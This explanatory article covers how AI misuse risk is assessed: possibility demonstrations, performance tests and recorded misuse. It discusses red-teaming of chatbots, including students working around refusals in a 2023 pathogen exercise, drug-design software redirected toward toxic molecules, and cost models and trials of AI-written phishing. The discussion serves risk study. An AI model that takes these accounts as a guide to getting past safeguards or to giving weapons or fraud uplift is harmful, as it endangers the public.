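# Performance testing of claimed AI misuse capabilities in risk assessment

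## Three kinds of evidence about AI misuse

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm. The main concerns are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, fraud, and voter manipulation. Most of the systems in question are general-purpose, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can write text and code, answer scientific questions and operate other software. Students, programmers and criminals may all want the same abilities from them. Anyone trying to limit misuse therefore has to work out how much a system would actually help someone who means harm.

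*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes debates over how freely companies should release their models, whether governments should regulate AI, and whether developers should stop building more capable systems. People cite misuse as a reason to act in each of these debates, but the evidence is uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the use of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how serious it is remain scarce. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices (people with little or no training in the field) develop biological weapons. Safeguards are measures that stop a system from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters. The companies had weaker grounds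 for adding them than if their tests had measured a danger.

### One claim, three questions

The claim that people can use system X for harm Y may mean that X has done Y, or something close to it, at least once. It may also mean that X does Y well enough to be worth an attacker's effort, or that attackers already use X for Y. Someone can be right about one of these claims and wrong about the others.

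Josh Goldstein, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Girish Sastry, then at the AI company OpenAI, built their framework on this separation. They call the stages plausibility, performance and observed use (PPOu). Evidence of the "at least once" kind is more plainly called a possibility demonstration. A performance test measures, systematically and repeatably, how well a system does a claimed harmful task or helps a person do it. Recorded misuse is evidence that real people have used a system for harm.

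| Kind of evidence | Question | Usual methods | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility demonstration ("plausibility") | Can X do Y at all? | Adversarial probing by people or by other AI systems | Whether X beats the tools an attacker already has |
| Performance test ("performance") | How well does X do Y? | Benchmarks, experiments, models of an attacker's costs and gains | Who will try, and how defences will hold up |
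| Recorded misuse ("observed use") | Do people use X for Y? | Monitoring by AI companies, investigations, incident databases | What went undetected, and what newer systems will change |

Somebody first has to decide which harms to examine. The model is usually obvious, since it is the one a company is training or about to sell, but the possible harms are close to endless. Goldstein and Sastry call this step "Stage 0" and suggest several ways to list the harms: ask experts in different fields, study how people misused earlier technologies, review published taxonomies of risk, look at what worries policymakers, and search high-risk systems for weak points.

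Designing a test takes more than a list of harms. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft set of voluntary guidelines, recommends that developers write a "threat profile" for each harm on the list before they train a model. The profile identifies the attacker, the harm, the sequence of steps the attacker must complete before harm occurs (the attack chain), and the steps where the model might help. The same ability can appear in several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a national government would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways, and the guidelines treat them as separate threats.

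### Can the system do it at all?

A possibility demonstration usually comes from red-teaming, a computer security practice in which testers think like an adversary and try to make a system do what its owner never intended. For example, to test whether a language model could help someone engineer a dangerous biological agent, testers first work out which skills the task requires. They then define what would count as the model doing it before they try to make it do so.

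Performance tests do not have to produce the harm itself. Goldstein and Sastry reason that if a model can devise new harmless chemicals, it could plausibly devise harmful ones too. How closely the tested task must resemble the harmful one is a matter of judgment, and there is no standard measure. Goldstein and Sastry suggest borrowing the safety margin from engineering. Under this approach, a model that falls just short today may still count as capable, because further training could close the gap.

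The choice of tester also matters. A company's own staff know the model best, but they may know little about weapons or crime and may feel pressure to play down problems in a product their employer wants to release. Outside contractors bring wider expertise, but a confidentiality agreement may discourage them from speaking up. A third party, such as a government institute, could oversee the work instead. AI systems can also do some of the testing, because judging an output is often easier than generating one and they can produce test cases cheaply.

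Red-teaming is fairly quick, and a developer can do it before a model's public release. A successful test reduces uncertainty about whether the misuse is feasible, but it does not show whether the model would give an attacker anything that a search engine or existing software would not. A failed test is harder to interpret, because testers might have succeeded with more elicitation, meaning more effort to draw out the model's best performance.

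### How well does it do it?

An attacker choosing between tools will care about how good the results are, how often they are right, what they cost and how much skill it takes to get them. Performance tests are meant to measure these things. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score different AI systems in the same way. Making a biological agent requires some knowledge of biology, so a tester might start by giving the model a graduate biology exam.

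Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow direct comparison between systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, recommends them particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. Scores can be inflated if the model saw the answers during training, if it exploits a quirk in the questions, such as the longest option usually being correct, or if developers tuned it to score well. Even without these problems, benchmarks poorly reproduce the conditions of a laboratory or a defended computer network.

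Experiments with people test more directly whether an AI system would help someone cause harm. Researchers give participants a task and an AI system to help with it, and compare them with a control group that does the same task without the AI system, usually with ordinary internet access. Uplift is the improvement that comes from access to the AI system, compared with the tools people would otherwise use. When the real task would be dangerous, researchers use a safe substitute task that they think needs the same skills.

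The control group is easy to leave out. In June 2023 Soice and colleagues reported an exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers and journalists noticed the exercise, but, as Goldstein and Sastry point out, it included no comparison with a tool such as Google, so it could not show what the chatbot had added. Later studies that did make a comparison had less clear-cut results.

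Some experiments take place outside the laboratory. Kreps and Kriner sent letters, some written by people and some by a language model, to 7,132 US state legislators to test whether a bad actor could fake constituents' views. The legislators' offices replied to the AI-written letters only a few percent less often. The experiment realistically measured one step of misuse, but nobody can ethically go further by giving a new model to a state-backed propaganda agency to see how the agency uses it.

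Researchers can also estimate on paper what an attacker stands to gain. Musser, for example, modelled the cost of running a propaganda campaign with a language model, and examined how the savings change with the share of usable outputs and the risk of discovery. Such estimates depend on what the model is compared with. If the claim is that a model is better at one technical job, the natural comparison is with the specialised software that already does it.

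Performance tests thus reduce uncertainty about how useful a model is for misuse, and their results can lead testers to re-examine a harm they had ranked low. They don't show whether a real attack would succeed. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that a model may help with only a few steps in an attack, while physical equipment, distribution or controls on materials determine whether it succeeds. A score for a model with safeguards would also understate the help available to an attacker who obtains the model without them.

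### Do people use it for that?

With records of actual misuse, researchers don't have to guess what attackers would do. Companies that run their own models can look for suspicious requests. Journalists and independent investigators can interview criminals, follow their forums or examine leaked chat logs. Incident databases collect cases so that researchers can look for patterns.

Goldstein and Sastry propose looking at the specific application, the actor and the frequency in cases of AI misuse. Any of these may surprise analysts, who might expect terrorists to ask a language model about new chemical weapons but find them using it for the logistics of an ordinary attack. Similarly, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that public source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to escape detection.

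Incident records are incomplete because people who misuse AI try to hide it. Anyone can also download open-weight models and run them where no company monitors their use. The known cases may differ systematically from the hidden ones, so even a long list of incidents can mislead. The records also cover older systems, and a group that had no use for last year's model may find this year's worth adopting. Few recorded incidents are therefore weak evidence of safety, especially for a newly released model.

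### Likelihood and severity

None of these stages measures risk as a whole. Bengio and colleagues define risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm", and the U.S. AI Safety Institute defines it similarly. CSET states in its summary of the framework that Goldstein and Sastry address likelihood and leave severity to other research.

The simplest way to combine likelihood and cost is to multiply them. In an invented example, a fraud with a 10% chance of happening in a year and a cost of $1 million has an expected cost of $100,000. An attack with a 0.1% chance and a cost of $1 billion has an expected cost of $1 million. If an AI system doubled both chances, it would add $100,000 to the expected cost of the fraud and $1 million to that of the attack. A performance test might help to show that the system doubled the chances, but it would not measure how much the fraud or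 the attack would cost.

A performance test provides only part of an estimate of likelihood. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) divides risk assessment into the standard steps of identifying a hazard, analysing its frequency and analysing its consequences. Choosing what to test identifies the hazard, and the test score covers part of the frequency analysis. The rest of that analysis depends on whether attackers would adopt the tool, which in turn depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, needs little skill and gets past existing defences.

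Lukošiūtė and Swanda use the example of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to trick people into giving away passwords and other sensitive data. Language models write such messages cheaply and well, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda saw little adoption by attackers. They also judged that the models made phishing only modestly more severe, because people could already write the messages and writing them is a small part of the operation. Their point about adoption is out of date, since a year later Bengio and colleagues described criminal groups and state-associated attackers as actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. Their argument about severity does not depend on how many attackers use the models.

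Likelihood and severity overlap somewhat in practice. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list a wider pool of attackers under impact, but acknowledge that more attackers also means more frequent attacks. Recorded misuse can inform estimates of both likelihood and severity, since a real case shows how much damage someone did. Performance tests mostly inform estimates of likelihood. This is easy to forget when a company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said in advance that it will add protections or restrict a system. A test can show that a model has reached the threshold, but the company has already made a judgment about how much harm would follow when it chose where to set it.

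### Limits of the framework

The framework covers only harms that someone has thought of, so good results on all of them are no evidence about other harms. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of an AI system that imitates voices and intrudes on air traffic radio. If nobody raises the possibility, no red team will look for the necessary abilities, and no experimenter will check whether pilots would be fooled.

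The order of the stages is also a simplification, as Goldstein and Sastry say. Performance tests take time, so a model may be in public use, and investigators may be collecting cases of misuse, before the tests are finished. A case may reveal a harm that was not on the list and start a new round of red-teaming. The U.S. AI Safety Institute likewise describes managing misuse risk as iterative, and advises developers to revise their estimates as evidence from real use comes in.

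Another limit concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight. Goldstein and Sastry wrote mainly about people who use AI as a tool, and researchers measure uplift by comparing how such a person performs with and without the system. If an agent carries out a cyberattack by itself, there may be no assisted person to measure, so Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing the agent with human experts.

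## What a single demonstration proves

A single success is enough to show that something is possible. For others to check it, the demonstrator has to specify the system, the task and what counted as success. "A chatbot helped design a weapon" is too vague. A checkable claim might be that a particular model, questioned by a biologist, wrote a plan that a second biologist judged workable. Even this claim omits how many attempts it took, whether anyone else could repeat it, and what the first biologist could have found in a library.

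Making the same request 200 times and counting the workable plans is a simple performance test. A red-team exercise can produce different kinds of evidence. It may end in a demonstration or in nothing, and it may also yield a rough success rate if the testers log every attempt.

A demonstration also differs from a recorded incident. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), proposes defining an AI incident as an event that leads to actual harm and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly do so. Under these definitions, a demonstration that harms nobody is at most a hazard.

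People and software still confuse demonstrations with recorded misuse. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots gave scientists information about biological weapons. It also mentions a doctor in India who had consulted ChatGPT and whom police accused of plotting a poison attack. In the OECD's incident monitor, an AI-generated label on the entry *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) classes the whole story as an incident. The doctor's case is recorded misuse if the accusation is true, but the scientists' conversations are demonstrations, and the arrest doesn't change what they prove.

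### Succeeding once and being useful

A single successful demonstration shows that the system's chance of success on one attempt is greater than zero. If nobody made any other attempts, the success also sets a weak lower limit of 5% on that chance, because a system with a lower chance would succeed on its only attempt less than one time in twenty. That limit doesn't hold if the demonstrator made many attempts and reported only the best.

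Whether an AI system is useful to attackers depends on how often it succeeds, how much it costs to use, and what alternatives they have. A single demonstration doesn't measure any of these. Suppose each attempt costs c, checking its result costs v, and attempts succeed independently with probability p. An attacker then needs 1/p attempts on average, so a success costs about (c + v)/p. The system saves the attacker money only if this is less than the cost of the best other way to get the same result.

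A demonstration may be weak evidence of danger even when nobody disputes what happened. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far one result can shift belief for a given amount of testing. Kaur finds that a test's value depends on how well it distinguishes between the competing hypotheses, and that a high rate of successful attacks is not enough to make it informative. In an invented example, a red team gets an alarming answer from 95% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones. Someone who initially thought a model was equally likely to be dangerous or harmless should put the chance that it is dangerous at only 54% after seeing such an answer. If only 5% of harmless models gave such answers, the figure would be 95%.

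### Red-teaming as a method

Bengio and colleagues point out that red-teamers, unlike a fixed benchmark, can change their approach as they learn how a model behaves. Red-teamers can also look for a model's worst behaviour instead of its average and, with enough access, train the model further on the dangerous task. Goldstein and Sastry reason that a model that fails even after such training is unlikely to manage the task without it.

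This flexibility makes the results hard to reproduce. Bengio and colleagues report that the outcome can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attacks they run and which tools the model can use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on what a red-team exercise should cover, how to structure it or how to assess it. Two teams may report different findings about the same model because one gave the model better tools or had an extra week to test it.

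Developers acknowledge some of these limits. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has called red-teaming a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) warns that findings may no longer hold after the developer updates the model. Red-teaming is a good way to find things worth measuring, but measuring them takes further work.

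### The classroom exercise of 2023

The best-known demonstration with chatbots is a student exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) asked whether chatbots would help people without scientific training to cause a pandemic. Three groups of three or four students, who had heard experts talk about biological risks but had no relevant technical background, were given an hour to question GPT-4 and several other chatbots.

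Besides suggesting the four pathogens, the chatbots outlined how scientists obtain such viruses and pointed to published protocols and possible suppliers. Two groups had to work around occasional refusals, and the third met none. Soice and colleagues judged that the chatbots picked the viruses and sources an expert would, but missed one important requirement.

Soice and colleagues describe the exercise as qualitative, without repeated prompts or detailed records. The paper relies on what each group reported at the end of the hour. The exercise had no control group, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices, but nobody attempted laboratory work.

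The paper's conclusions went further than this. Its abstract predicts that language models will make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents. The body acknowledges that chatbots at the time could not reliably guide a non-expert through causing a pandemic. It attributes this mainly to how little the public knows about which agents could cause one, and says that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one.

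Within months, two US senators cited the exercise when they asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to look into AI and biological weapons, the news site Science|Business reported. Some experts were more sceptical. Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists said that an average person lacks the laboratory know-how, which takes years to acquire. Oliver Crook, an Oxford researcher, worried more about trained scientists moving into unfamiliar fields than about high school students. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) noted that designing a virus on a screen is different from making and releasing one.

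### The drug-design software of 2022

A year earlier, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues had published *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a demonstration with a more specialised tool. Urbina and Ekins work for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company whose software proposes new drug molecules and normally avoids toxic ones. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to give a conference talk on how such software could be misused. "The thought had never previously struck us", the four wrote in the article, whose first page appears in slides by Ekins.

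The 2022 paper "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" describes an experiment in which researchers set drug-discovery software to favour predicted toxicity. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included several known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that a model predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

The known agents are the most convincing part of the result. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the researchers asked for substances similar to one nerve agent without entering its exact structure, and the software proposed that agent anyway. This suggests that the software was searching the right region of chemical space, but it does not show how many of the other molecules would be toxic, stable or possible to make. The researchers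 chose not to narrow down the list or test anything on it, a decision that the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe praised. They also did not compare the list with what a chemist could find in the literature or with the output of older software.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, concludes that the demonstration showed how easily someone can redirect such software, but did not show that the new molecules are toxic. The review attributes the danger to this ease. That is a fair reading, but redirection would matter much less if nearly all the proposed molecules were harmless or impossible to make.

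The company briefed White House officials, and Ekins lists later talks to defence, chemical weapons and arms control bodies, along with a call from the FBI. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that things that look possible in theory have repeatedly failed in practice. She thought regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology would readily help someone develop a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied, in effect, that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process. Ekins now asks in his slides whether the work should have been done.

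### From a demonstration to a risk

Both demonstrations led people to conclude that AI had made an attack more likely. That conclusion needs at least four premises:

1. The system's output is correct.
2. A real attacker could obtain it again.
3. The attacker could act on it.
4. The attacker could not get the same help as easily elsewhere.

The argument works only if all four hold. A reader who gives each an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance.

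| Premise | MIT classroom exercise | Drug-design software |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Partly checked: the researchers judged the answers mostly sound but found an omission | Partly checked: the list included known agents, but nobody tested the new molecules |
| Obtainable again | Partly checked: three groups got overlapping answers, without repeated prompts | Not tested with outsiders: specialists ran their own software, though similar software was public |
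| Usable | Untested: nobody did laboratory work | Untested: nobody made a molecule |
| Not as easy to get elsewhere | Untested: no group worked without chatbots | Untested: no comparison with other methods |

A fluent answer can be wrong in ways that only a specialist would notice. According to slides shown to the California State Assembly, which draw on a red-team study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, models sometimes mislead users, and few users are competent enough to correct them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that models from mid-2025 often gave novices wrong advice during a laboratory trial, but that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This makes the first premise easier to accept now than in 2023.

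Whether a result can be repeated depends on the person as well as the model. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test a chatbot, got a detailed attack plan from it, but he knew what to ask and could recognise a serious answer. Developers also change their models. Google told the New York Times that its newest models would refuse the more serious of the requests that scientists had shared. The result may still be repeatable after such a change, because older versions often remain available. The Star describes a chatbot that refused a question and suggested switching to an older version of itself.

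Whether an attacker could act on the output depends on the attacker's expertise. Kevin Esvelt, who co-wrote the classroom study, asked ChatGPT for help in assembling a pathogen as a demonstration for a 2023 White House meeting, and a colleague brought a box of the unassembled biological pieces. The demonstration went beyond text to include physical materials, but Esvelt is a genetic engineer, so it showed little about what novices could do. Experienced actors may need different help. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said that they may struggle more to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. A demonstration that adds nothing for a novice may therefore still matter for assessing the risk from experienced actors.

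The fourth premise is about marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds to what already exists. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) looked at seven studies of how people might misuse openly released models. They found six incomplete as analyses of marginal risk, often because the studies did not establish how much risk already existed or how well current defences would work. They say these studies are not enough, on their own, to show that the models increased the risk to society, though they do not call the studies flawed.

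In *A different shade of grey*, a critique of the drug-design work, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, given how many chemical agents already exist. But the public availability of information doesn't fully answer the concern, because a chatbot that gathers scattered information, explains it and answers follow-up questions may save someone months. Researchers can test whether it does by measuring time and effort.

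AI companies dispute the same premises when they respond to demonstrations. An Anthropic safety leader told the New York Times that plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act, which challenges the first and third premises. Google said the information in some of the conversations was already public, which challenges the fourth. The Star reports no measurements supporting these replies, so neither the replies nor the demonstrations test the premises.

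### When a demonstration is enough

Demonstrations remain valuable because one success is enough to refute the claim that a model cannot do something. They can also change a model before its release. Relman's testing led the company to add safeguards before release, although he thought them insufficient.

A single demonstration can reveal harms that nobody had listed. Relman said that the chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The drug designers had worked with toxicity predictions for years before an invitation led them to consider using those predictions to seek out toxic molecules rather than avoid them.

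The case for acting on a demonstration alone is strongest when the harm would be extreme. Soice and colleagues argued that the consequences of failure in pandemic biology may be too severe to take chances. They proposed three measures that they considered a small burden compared with a pandemic: third-party testing of new models, better screening of DNA orders, and removing the most dangerous papers from training data. They estimated that these papers make up under 1% of the publications in a large biomedical database.

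Whether this reasoning justifies a precaution depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose a developer sees a 2% chance that all four premises hold for its model, and that if they do, the model raises the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by one in 100,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. A filter that costs $50,000 a year and removes most of that risk is worth having, but withdrawing a model that does tens of millions of dollars' worth of good would be hard to justify on these figures. Large enough estimates of the risk would justify withdrawal, but a demonstration does little to show which estimates are right.

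Precaution also has drawbacks for research. Anthropic says it accepts some unnecessary refusals of biology questions, and sceptics fear that tighter limits would hold back new medicines. Demonstrations carry a risk too, since an attacker may learn something from a detailed account. After the researchers had censored the drug-design article themselves, the journal's editor and reviewers removed more details.

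### One success in a thousand attempts

The distinction between succeeding once and being useful seems weakest when an attacker needs only one success. Kapoor and colleagues describe this situation in computer security, where defenders must deal with every vulnerability but an attacker needs only one that works. A system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would score 0.1% on a benchmark but might still be dangerous.

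If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, that chance is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. If making and checking each attempt costs ten cents, a success costs about $100 on average. Many attackers would pay that, so in this case a very unreliable system is useful to them.

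However, this conclusion depends on each check costing ten cents. Checking can be that cheap for software, where a program can run each attempt and report whether it worked, but a laboratory protocol can't be checked this way. If each check took $500 of laboratory work, the average cost of a success would rise to about $500,000, and a novice might not recognise the one good answer among 999 bad ones.

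The success rate matters just as much. A system that succeeds once in a million attempts can produce the same demonstration as a reliable one, but at ten cents an attempt, each success would cost an average of $100,000. Repeated attempts won't help if the system fails for the same reason every time.

Attempts may also expose the attacker. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 0.5% chance of getting the attacker caught, the attacker will succeed before being caught only about one time in six. Testers who find a rare success can make the result far more informative by also reporting every failed attempt and explaining how they recognised the one that worked.

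## Measuring reliability, cost and ease of use

The success rate is only one measure of how well a system does a harmful task. A system can be strong on one of the properties below and weak on another.

| Property | What testers measure | Example from phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of output | Ratings by experts or by the intended audience | How suspicious readers find an email |
| Success rate | Share of attempts that achieve the goal | Share of recipients who click the link |
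| Cost | Money per attempt and per success | Computing and labour for each email |
| Speed | Time per attempt | Minutes to research a target and write |
| Ease of use | Skill and set-up time | Hours spent building the software |
| Risk of detection | Share of attempts that alert someone | Share of recipients who report the email |

An attacker might reject a system that is slow, awkward or often wrong, even if it can produce excellent output. Goldstein and Sastry judge, for example, that an expensive, finicky system would pose little threat if its malware were no better than what attackers can already make.

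An attacker can also lose far more from a mistake than the price of another attempt. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, many of them trafficking survivors, for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance-baiting. In these scams, criminals build a relationship by text message over weeks and then steer the victim into fake investments. All 34 insiders interviewed after mid-2024 reported daily use of ChatGPT for tasks such as translating and drafting messages. But the syndicates had their most skilled staff persuade victims to invest, because an error at that final stage could waste weeks of work.

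### Cost per success

If attempts are independent, a system that succeeds in 5% of attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per attempt and n is the number of attempts.

If each attempt costs $2 to run and $8 to check, the average cost per success is $10 divided by the success rate, or $200 at a 5% success rate and $20 at 50%. If a freelancer would do the same job for $100, using the system saves the attacker money only when its success rate is above 10%.

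In this example, reliability matters much more than the price of the AI. Making the 5% system free to run would only cut the cost of a success from $200 to $160, because checking accounts for most of the cost. The $200 is an average, and about one attacker in 13 would spend $500 on 50 attempts without a success.

### When the attacker can't recognise a success

These figures assume that the check is always right. Suppose instead that it accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 outputs from each system, the attacker would accept 45 good and 95 bad ones from the 5% system, and 450 good and 50 bad ones from the 50% system.

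If acting on a bad output wastes $1,000 in materials or time, a real success costs about $2,330 with the 5% system and $133 with the 50% system. The 5% system is now more than 17 times as expensive, compared with ten times when the check was perfect.

Some attackers don't need to check AI output before using it. Someone sending phishing emails can send every draft and see which links people click, because a failed email does the sender little harm unless a recipient reports it.

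### When attempts are not independent

A 5% average success rate could also come from a system that succeeds half the time on one task in ten and never on the others. An attacker who makes 20 attempts at a single task then has about a 10% chance of success, compared with 64% if the system succeeded 5% of the time on every task. Testers can detect this by repeating each task many times and reporting the results for each one.

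Human targets differ in a similar way. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that an organisation sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked the link in one campaign had a 20% chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. At the average click rate of 12.5%, ten emails to one person would get at least one click 74% of the time if the results were independent. If each result depends on the previous one as in these data, the figure falls to about 63%.

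A single report could also stop all the remaining attempts, if the security team responded by blocking the sender. Employees reported 5.6% of the emails as suspicious. If recipients acted independently, 20 emails would produce at least one report about 69% of the time.

### Musser's model of propaganda costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, applied this kind of accounting to propaganda. The model compares paying people to write short social media posts with paying them to review drafts from a language model. It has four steps:

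1. **Human writing.** A writer who earns w an hour and produces L posts an hour costs w/L per post. From reports on Russian operations, Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average of 44 cents a post.
2. **Human review.** If people review drafts α times as fast as they write posts, reviewing one costs w/(αL). Musser let α range from 2 to 10. At 6, the review costs about 7 cents, and the draft itself adds about 1 cent.
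3. **Usable share.** If only a share p of drafts are usable, a usable post costs the total from step 2 divided by p. That is about 11 cents when 75% are usable and 33 cents when 25% are. Below about 19%, human writing is cheaper.
4. **Discovery.** The company that runs the model may notice the misuse and close the account. If it does so with probability λ per draft, and each closure costs the propagandist P, this adds λP/p per usable post. Musser put P at half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. With 75% of drafts usable, a 1% detection rate adds 9 cents. A 4% rate adds 36 cents, which wipes out the saving.

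The worked figures use a single value for each input, but Musser also drew 10,000 combinations of values from the input ranges. On average, the language model began to save money once 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Monitoring looked much less effective if propagandists could switch to an open model whose drafts were usable 70% of the time. In that case, monitoring on the better model would add at most about $740,000 to their costs over the same campaign. Musser also found that training a model from scratch for propaganda would rarely be worth the cost, even for a government.

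Several inputs have changed since 2023, and the usable share has probably risen. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, judged that 71% of their AI-written phishing emails needed no changes, compared with 25% of such emails from 2023. Phishing emails differ from propaganda posts, but both are short persuasive texts.

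Open models have also become a practical alternative. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) produced thousands of tailored emails with open models on their own hardware, where no AI company could monitor the work. They reviewed the emails by hand for ethical reasons and removed only four.

If propagandists can skip the review too, the cost of a post in the worked example falls from 11 cents to about 1 cent. Almost all of that would be the price of running the language model, which hardly affected Musser's results. But the cost model leaves out the fake accounts needed to spread the posts, which may cost more than the writing, and it doesn't measure whether the posts persuade anyone.

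Propagandists may not choose the cheapest method. Musser points out that Russian operations made little use of deepfakes (realistic fake images and video) for years after the technology appeared. He suggests making a tool easier to use may affect adoption more than making it more capable.

### Phishing: from written emails to clicks

Phishing is easier to measure than propaganda because researchers can count clicks. In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used language models to write spear phishing emails (phishing messages tailored to each target) for more than 600 British members of Parliament. Each email cost a fraction of a cent and looked realistic to Hazell. He never sent them, so he measured their cost but not their success rate.

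Some researchers ask people to rate emails instead of sending them real attacks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared how suspicious people found AI-written and real phishing emails, because testing personalised attacks on their targets raises ethical concerns. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) measured how believable people found such emails and was not designed to estimate success in real attacks. Ratings are useful for comparing quality, but people judging an email may notice things they would miss while clearing an inbox.

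Heiding and colleagues did send their emails. They recruited 101 volunteers around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and revealed the deception afterwards. They randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups:

- Ordinary spam, adjusted to get past email filters: 12% clicked.
- An email by human experts: 54% clicked.
- Emails that AI researched, wrote and sent without help: 54% clicked.
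- AI emails that a person could correct: 56% clicked.

The AI clearly did better than ordinary spam, but the trial was too small to show that it equalled the experts. With about 25 people per group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, whereas the AI tailored each of its emails, so the trial didn't compare how well people and AI personalise messages.

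### The largest trial

Czybik and colleagues made that comparison in a trial with 7,741 employees of a German university. The trial was part of compulsory security training, so the employees didn't give individual consent, but the staff council had approved the training. The university warned everyone that there would be a phishing exercise.

About 10% of the employees who received a personalised AI email clicked, compared with about 4% of those who received a generic email, whether written by AI or by people. A senior researcher, who used the same kind of public information as the AI and spent seven minutes on each of 100 personalised emails, got a click rate of 24%.

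Czybik and colleagues report that personalised emails had almost three times the click rate of generic ones, but part of that difference comes from who received them. Only employees with public information online could get a personalised email, and most generic emails went to employees without any. Among employees who did have such information, roughly 5% clicked on generic emails written by people and 7% on generic emails written by AI. Compared with those rates, AI personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

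The AI emails were far cheaper, at about 3 cents each including the web searches, or about 29 cents per click. The researcher's emails took seven minutes each, which costs about $4 at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, or about $17 per click. An attacker who wants a particular person's password might still pay for the better email, but one who would accept anyone's password would choose the AI.

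The two trials produced click rates of 54% and 10% for AI emails. Czybik and colleagues regard their 10% as a lower bound because they used smaller open models and tested staff who had been trained and warned. It also isn't settled whether AI or people write more effective scams. A study at Brigham Young University found that people were more likely to fall for AI-written scams than human-written ones, according to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*.

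### What a click is worth

Criminals profit from clicks only if some of them lead to money. Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful attack brings in $136. They had no credible figure for how many clicks make money, so they used sales rates from online marketing. To calculate profit, they subtracted the US wage that the attacker could earn in an ordinary job. Their profit figures are rounded here.

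| Method | Labour per email | Profit per hour if 0.6% of clicks pay | If 2.35% pay | If 7.9% pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 15 minutes | −$34 | −$33 | −$30 |
| Human experts | 30 minutes | −$34 | −$31 | −$23 |
| AI | 1 minute | −$11 | $66 | $310 |
| AI with human corrections | 4.4 minutes | −$25 | $7 | $109 |

The AI's advantage in this model comes almost entirely from saved labour. However, the model counts 30 minutes of expert work for each recipient, even though about 25 people got the same email. If the 30 minutes were divided among those recipients, the experts would make about $52 an hour in the middle case, close to the AI's $66. Heiding and colleagues argue that one email would work less well on a larger and more varied group, so this correction applies only to targets with a lot in common.

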